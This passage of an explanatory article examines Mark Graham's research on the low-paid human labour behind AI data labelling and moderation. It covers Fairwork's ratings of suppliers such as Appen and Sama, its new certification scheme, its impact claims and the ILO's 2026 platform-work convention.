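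He also wants workers to organise across borders and consumers to pressure the brands they know, as anti-sweatshop campaigners did with clothing companies. He admits those campaigns did not end sweatshops. Some workers in Kenya have begun to organise, and 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reported on the Data Labelers Association there. One worker it described spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots.

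### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

A defender of the industry could reply that these jobs are still better than the alternatives, and Graham and Anwar partly agree. Describing their five years of research in Africa in Social Europe, they did not claim that most digital workers were badly paid by local standards or ungrateful for their jobs. They argued that high unemployment makes almost any job look good, so people overlook the risks, and that the workers receive only a tiny fraction of the profits from their labour.

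Other researchers have since produced evidence on both sides. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed several hundred people who did small tasks through platforms. These workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01, but their platform income averaged about $59 a month, when the minimum wage was about $147. Their monthly income fell below the minimum wage mostly because they worked an average of 12.3 hours a week. At the same hourly rate, a 40-hour week would bring in about $210 a month.

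Some of them may not have wanted more, since nearly half had another job. But 83 per cent said they did the work mainly out of financial necessity, and three-quarters relied on it to pay their bills. These findings fit Graham's account of oversupply better than an explanation based only on low hourly pay. Middlemen were involved here too, with 120 respondents using unofficial agents in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

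Conditions look worse in Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues' *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), a survey of 81 people, nearly all of them content moderators. Of those who reported their pay, 72 per cent earned $500 a month or less, below the Kenyan average of $590. Of those who answered a question about problems at work, 86 per cent reported high emotional stress and 83 per cent feared reprisals for speaking up. These figures agree closely with *Feeding the Machine*, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because officers of a moderators' union helped write the study and the union distributed the questionnaire. In addition, 83 per cent of respondents were out of work, and most of those who named an employer had worked for Sama, which Fairwork had also audited. The study's company data also need care, since they list one outsourcing firm as having three million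 employees.

The researchers say these workers want better conditions and recognition of their skills, and do not object to data work itself. The comparison with average earnings also does not answer the original objection, because many of the workers might otherwise have had no job or a worse one.

In Venezuela, good pay could disappear quickly. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an extract from a book based on interviews with 38 data workers, describes a family who returned from Colombia after losing their income in the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son began labelling street images on an old school computer and earned 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his first day. By December 2020 the family could earn $20 in a day, but then the best-paid task disappeared and rates fell. By the following summer they could not make the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their money.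 They were grateful for what they had earned but had to look for something else.

So the objection often holds for hourly pay but is much weaker on security. Graham argues that the jobs could be better and still exist, not that workers would be better off without them. He has quoted the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is small compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. He told Verdict that dozens of improvements cost nothing, such as clearer contracts, limits on shifts and a reliable way to reach managers. Higher wages do cost money, and his argument for them depends on rules or public pressure that still apply when the work moves to another country.

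### His views on the future of AI

Graham does not expect data work to disappear soon. He said in 2017 that some online workers were already training algorithms to do what people used to do. More recently, Verdict asked him about reports that leading AI companies needed less simple labelling. He replied that this might be true of individual companies but not of the industry as a whole, because new products need new data and old datasets need correcting. He drew on conversations with managers of data centres in Asia and Africa, who know their market but have an interest in believing that it will last. Even if he is right about total demand, the Venezuelan family's experience suggests that this would do little for workers whose own tasks have gone.

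He has also commented briefly on catastrophic risk. In the 2024 Oxford interview he said that discussion had focused on medium- to long-term existential dangers, but that "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present". This is an argument about priorities, and he didn't estimate the later dangers. Harm to workers today is not evidence that those dangers are small. When NU-Q Views asked whether AI could reach human levels of thinking, he said he would never rule it out, and that the technology would take people to "unpredictable, fascinating, and terrifying places" in the next decade or two.

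## What is Fairwork, and what has it changed?

Certifying fair employers was one of the four remedies Graham proposed in 2017. In February 2018 he and Jamie Woodcock, later his co-author on *The Gig Economy*, set out to create a certification scheme, in a project they called the Fairwork Foundation. Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development funded them for a year and a half to work out how to certify online labour platforms.

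### Why Fairwork rates companies in public

In *Towards a Fairer Platform Economy* (2018), Graham argued that platform workers needed help because they struggle to bargain together and know far less about the work than the platforms do. Independent assessments could supply some of the missing information and put workers in touch with unions and regulators.

Fairwork originally planned to issue certificates but spent its first years publishing ratings. A company has to apply for a certificate, whereas researchers can rate it without its consent. Graham said in the University of Oxford's *Raising standards for workers in the global digital economy* that he wanted the scores to show that low pay and dangerous conditions "are choices made by societies, governments, and companies".

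The Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin Social Science Centre (WZB) ran the project together. Richard Heeks, a professor of digital development at the University of Manchester, co-developed the scoring framework and led its extension across the Global South, according to Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*. Patrick Feuerstein, a sociologist at the WZB, co-leads the German team, and Janaki Srinivasan has helped lead the Indian one. National teams do most of the rating. Fairwork (2023) reported that by the end of 2022 the network had over 230 researchers and had issued 353 ratings.

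Later funders included Germany's development agency GIZ, the Ford Foundation, the European Research Council and several trade union confederations, according to *Improving Working Conditions in the Digital Economy*, a case study by the European Union's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA). Most of the funders named are public bodies or foundations, though a company with a low score might object to the union money, since one of Fairwork's five principles rewards companies for working with unions.

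### How a company gets its score

Fairwork drew up its principles from existing labour standards and from workshops with platforms, unions and workers' organisations in Berlin, Geneva, Bangalore and Johannesburg. The five principles are fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and each is worth two points. Fairwork's *How can we measure whether gig work is fair work?* describes the first point as a minimum standard and the second as a more ambitious target. A company can earn the second only if it has the first, and all ten points count equally.

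Researchers collect evidence from documents, managers and workers, and compare what managers promise with what workers experience. If managers refuse to take part, the researchers score the company using the other two sources. Reviewers from other national teams then check the scores so that a score of six in Kenya means roughly the same as a six in Germany.

A company can miss a point either because it fell short of the standard or because nobody could find enough evidence that it met it. EU-OSHA regards this as an incentive to cooperate, since a company can only gain by supplying proof. It also makes low scores hard to interpret, because a secretive company with decent conditions may score the same as one with poor conditions.

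Most scores are low. The 270 platforms rated in 2023 averaged 1.2 out of ten, and only a little over a quarter earned the most commonly awarded point, for clear contract terms. Results were similar in Fairwork's 2025 report on online work, where only 4 of the 16 platforms could show that workers earned at least the local minimum wage after costs, according to HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*. In 2023, the translation platform Creative Words became the first to score ten, after making 14 changes. This shows that at least one translation business can meet all the standards, though a taxi or delivery app has different costs.

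### Appen's four points

Fairwork has since written a version of its principles for companies that do data work for AI. Fairwork (2025) used it to assess Appen, which supplies labelled data to clients such as Amazon and Nvidia. Appen claims more than a million freelancers worldwide, but the assessment covered only its office in Imus, near Manila, where about 1,400 people did data work. Researchers visited the office, surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14 in more depth. The assessment ran from September 2024 to October 2025.

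| Standard | Point awarded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Yes | Basic pay was about ₱644 a day, against a legal minimum of ₱560 |
| Living wage | No | Too little evidence that pay reached a living wage |
| Safe conditions | No | Demanding targets caused strain and discouraged breaks |
| Paid leave and safety net | No | Workers had no paid leave in their first year |
| Decent contracts | No | Contracts lasted only as long as a client's project, with unpaid gaps |
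| Secure employment | No | Long-serving workers could not get permanent contracts |
| Fair treatment | Yes | Appen had anti-harassment policies and a right to appeal against dismissal |
| Data and appeals | Yes | Workers could contest quality checks, and Appen had dropped its monitoring software |
| Worker voice | Yes | Appen set up a monthly forum with elected leaders |
| Democratic governance | No | Appen had yet to engage with unions |

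The living wage point depended on how a living wage was defined. Appen's managers argued that the figure published by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, described what a whole family needed, and a family may have two earners. The foundation told Fairwork to keep applying it to each worker, because nobody could estimate how many earners each family had. Whichever reading is right, 57 per cent of survey respondents worried most of the time or always about covering their living costs.

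Some projects measured "tool time", the hours a worker spent submitting tasks, and counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity. Marites, who tags thousands of images a day, said she and her colleagues clicked one another's mice so they could go to the toilet. Workers also went without pay when a client had no tasks for them. Managers said these gaps usually lasted no more than a week, but Marites had sometimes waited months.

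Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave and more counselling, and it deleted a clause from its privacy notice that allowed it to collect data on union membership. Extending paid leave to new staff and offering permanent contracts remained goals for later.

The two management points are the hardest to reconcile with what workers said. Carlos, another long-serving worker, told the researchers that he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. Other interviewees called their managers supportive, and most workers thought the policies against harassment were effective. But complaints like Carlos's kept Sama, a rival company, from getting the same points. Two companies' totals can differ partly because scorers must decide how much weight to give a policy and how much to give a worker who doubts it.

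### Sama's promises and Tinkogroup's paperwork

Sama employs over 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda and advertises its work as responsible AI. Fairwork first assessed it in 2023 and found no evidence to award it any points. Sama then supplied more documents and agreed to 24 changes, and its score rose to five. In a second assessment, researchers could not confirm that Sama had made seven of the changes, and Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to three.

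The fall does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork had given points partly for promises, while in 2025 it counted only policies and practices already in place. Some things had improved, such as contracts, which now lasted as long as the client's project. But Sama still offered no permanent contracts, and it "benched" workers without pay between contracts. Its living wage calculation also left out the cost of feeding dependants. Its minimum salary in Kenya rose by about 2 per cent during the assessment, to roughly $238 a month.

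Sama agreed to take part in the second assessment but refused access to its offices and would not approve a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other organisations and social media. Workers recruited this way may be unhappier than average, but a company that controls access can keep researchers from meeting unhappy workers. Many of the 32 said they feared retaliation for speaking up, and Sama scored zero for both management and representation.

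The second assessment produced 22 changes or commitments. For instance, after workers reported unpaid overtime, Sama rewrote its policy so that compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and similar activities counted as paid time. Fairwork accepted the new policy, which Sama had announced to workers and managers, as enough for the minimum wage point, but only a later check of hours and payslips could confirm that workers were paid for this time.

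The assessment of Tinkogroup has the same problem. Tinkogroup is a much smaller company, registered in Estonia, with about 55 contractors, most of them in Ukraine. Fairwork (2026) surveyed 23 of the contractors, interviewed eight and recorded 15 changes, all of which introduced or amended a written document. Contractors gained a written right to refuse disturbing tasks, a formal complaints procedure and twice-yearly reviews of their hourly rates. These are real gains for people who had relied on informal arrangements, provided that managers follow the rules.

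But none of the changes directly raised pay. The contractors earned an average of about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, nearly twice the Ukrainian minimum wage but below estimates of a living wage in the cities where they lived. They had no paid leave. Trainees worked for two months on a verbal agreement, and one of the contracts still let Tinkogroup dismiss people "for any reason", although the company had removed the phrase from another document.

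Fairwork scored Tinkogroup but did not publish the score, even though it argued in the same report that public scores create accountability. Readers can see the findings under each principle but cannot easily compare Tinkogroup with Sama or Appen.

### The spinout and its certificates

All three companies are suppliers, and many of their problems start with clients who can cancel a project or demand a lower price. Fairwork therefore created a certificate for lead firms, the companies that commission the work, and was offering it by the time the 2025 reports came out. Fairwork Ltd, a non-profit University of Oxford spinout with no shareholders, now runs it, and Graham is the Executive Director. The company dates from 19 March 2026, according to *Fairwork Ltd* (2026) in the company directory CorpSignals, and Heeks and Feuerstein became directors on 30 April.

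Fairwork certifies lead firms at two levels. For Fairwork Onboard, a firm must let investigators examine the work and hear from workers anonymously, accept the findings and agree to a binding plan with deadlines for fixing problems. The certificate lasts 12 months. It confirms that there has been an inspection and that there is a plan, so a firm can hold it while workers still earn less than a living wage. Fairwork Endorsed requires the firm to have carried out the plan and remedied the harms, and it remains valid only while improvement continues. The stages before a first decision take 23 to 40 weeks.

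A certificate normally covers one project or set of contracts, not everything the firm does. Labelling, content moderation, transcription and some customer support qualify, while model development and data centres usually don't. A technology company could therefore have one well-run labelling project certified and buy the rest of its data elsewhere. Fairwork tries to limit this by printing the scope and expiry date on every certification mark and by refusing scopes too narrow for a credible assessment.

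Firms can also buy a one-off confidential audit. Fairwork treats the audit as separate from certification on its current site, but promises Onboard status to audit-only clients too in *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, a page on Oxford's website. A buyer who sees the Onboard badge may want to check which rules the firm followed.

The company being assessed pays for certification. Fairwork's *Certification FAQs* says the cost depends on the number of suppliers, their locations and the depth of the work, but gives no price list. Fairwork says it has no commercial stake in the outcome of a certification, and it has no shareholders to take a profit. But a certifier that depends on fees needs firms to keep applying, and a reputation for failing them could discourage them. When grants paid for the ratings, Fairwork could give a company zero without losing a customer. The two case studies on its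 site, of the suppliers Sama and Humans in the Loop, both come from the rating programme, so they offer little evidence yet of how strict the certifier will be.

### What the impact figures count

In November 2026, Fairwork's site advertised more than 880 company ratings, more than 440 "verified improvements delivered", 41 countries and over 16 million "workers whose conditions improved". Fairwork compiles these numbers itself and describes them as illustrative.

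The number of ratings is the most straightforward figure, though it is larger than the number of companies because Fairwork has rated some of them more than once. Fairwork's *Impact* page puts the number of improvements at 443, but describes them as changes that 88 companies "have agreed to make". Agreed changes may not be carried out, as Sama's record shows. An earlier Fairwork list, *Platform Changes*, counts 144 changes for 2022, including an Austrian cleaning company's commitment to start auditing its subcontractors.

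The changes also vary in how much they cost a company and how much they help workers, but a new appeals procedure and a living wage each count as one change. Fair management accounts for 140 of the changes, fair pay for 65 and representation for only 37.

It is unclear how Fairwork arrived at 16 million workers. The figure averages more than 180,000 for each of the 88 companies, which suggests that it includes everyone registered on the large platforms that changed a policy. If so, many of them may have gained nothing. Graham's own figures on oversupply suggest that most people registered on such platforms have never found paid work there, and a better appeals process does little for them. It would be safer to say that 16 million people may fall under rules that Fairwork helped to change.

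The case that Fairwork caused many of the changes is stronger. The new policies at Appen and Tinkogroup addressed specific problems that researchers had raised, often only months earlier, and it is hard to believe that so many were coincidental. Only repeat assessments like Sama's can show whether the policies last.

Fairwork has also had some influence on governments, although it admits that it is hard to link a law directly to its research. Its Indian team took part in consultations on Rajasthan's 2023 law on gig workers, the first in India to give them a social safety net. That year, the American senator Ed Markey and several colleagues drew on the AI principles in a letter to technology companies about data workers. At a hearing in Berlin's parliament, delivery companies had to answer publicly for their scores.

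### Voluntary standards and their critics

Some of the bluntest criticism of voluntary change comes from inside Fairwork. Jonas Valente, who co-leads its research on online platforms, told HRreview that voluntary improvements "have proved insufficient and will never be enough". Fairwork (2025) also concluded in its report on those platforms that companies' own rules could not guarantee fair standards.

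Graham responds by treating certification as a supplement to law. In *The legislation surrounding AI supply chains just got tighter*, Graham (2026) welcomed the British government's plan to make companies with a turnover above £350 million look for and deal with labour abuses in their supply chains. He warned of "fairwashing", in which companies meet a rule on paper but change little in practice, and advised companies to get third-party certification. He has an obvious interest in that advice. An Onboard badge could itself serve as fairwashing if a firm displayed it for a year and then let it lapse.

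Confidentiality makes this harder to detect. Audit reports stay private unless the client publishes them, and even certified firms must agree before Fairwork publishes its findings. This fits poorly with the 2018 plan, which relied on making production networks transparent. However, confidentiality may make firms more willing to open their payroll records, and a private audit that leads to higher wages helps workers more than a public score of zero that a company ignores. Outsiders cannot tell how often private audits raise wages.

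Unlike ratings, certification also depends on a company's cooperation. Fairwork could score Sama without entering its offices, but it will not certify a firm that denies access to suppliers or obstructs contact with workers. This protects the certificate's value, but it also means the worst employers can stay out unless their clients insist. Fairwork can suspend or revoke certificates, and it has opened a public site, Fairwork Audit Watch, where workers and insiders can report on companies, including those that have not signed up.

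Another criticism is that the principles are incomplete. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defines decent work through 11 elements. In *Fairwork vis-à-vis ILO Decent Work Standards*, Heeks (2021) acknowledged that his own framework was "not as comprehensive". He explained that platforms do not control some elements, such as a country's economic conditions, and that the researchers had found no child or forced labour. The second reason is weaker for data work, as the case of the 13-year-old labeller in Venezuela shows. The principles also left out job security in 2021, but the AI version now includes it. EU-OSHA adds that ten points are too few to capture health and safety in detail, and suggests that specialists develop extra measures.

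### The 2026 convention

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy, the first global treaty of its kind. Governments that ratify it must enforce it. It gives platform workers the right to a written explanation of important automated decisions, and to a review with human involvement if a platform withholds their pay or suspends them. They also have the right to bargain collectively, whether or not they count as employees. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) welcomed the treaty but criticised vague wording on automated decisions and noted that some protections do not extend equally to all workers.

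In 2022, Fairwork led a manifesto that aimed to inform the ILO's debate. In October 2024, as part of the preparations for that debate, its Belgian lead researcher, Valeria Pulignano, presented findings on care platforms to an international union committee. There is no documented case of Fairwork changing the treaty's text.

The convention will probably do little for the people in Sama's and Appen's offices, who work for outsourcing companies rather than through platforms. Supply chain laws like the one planned in Britain are more relevant to these workers, because they put duties on the large companies that buy the work.
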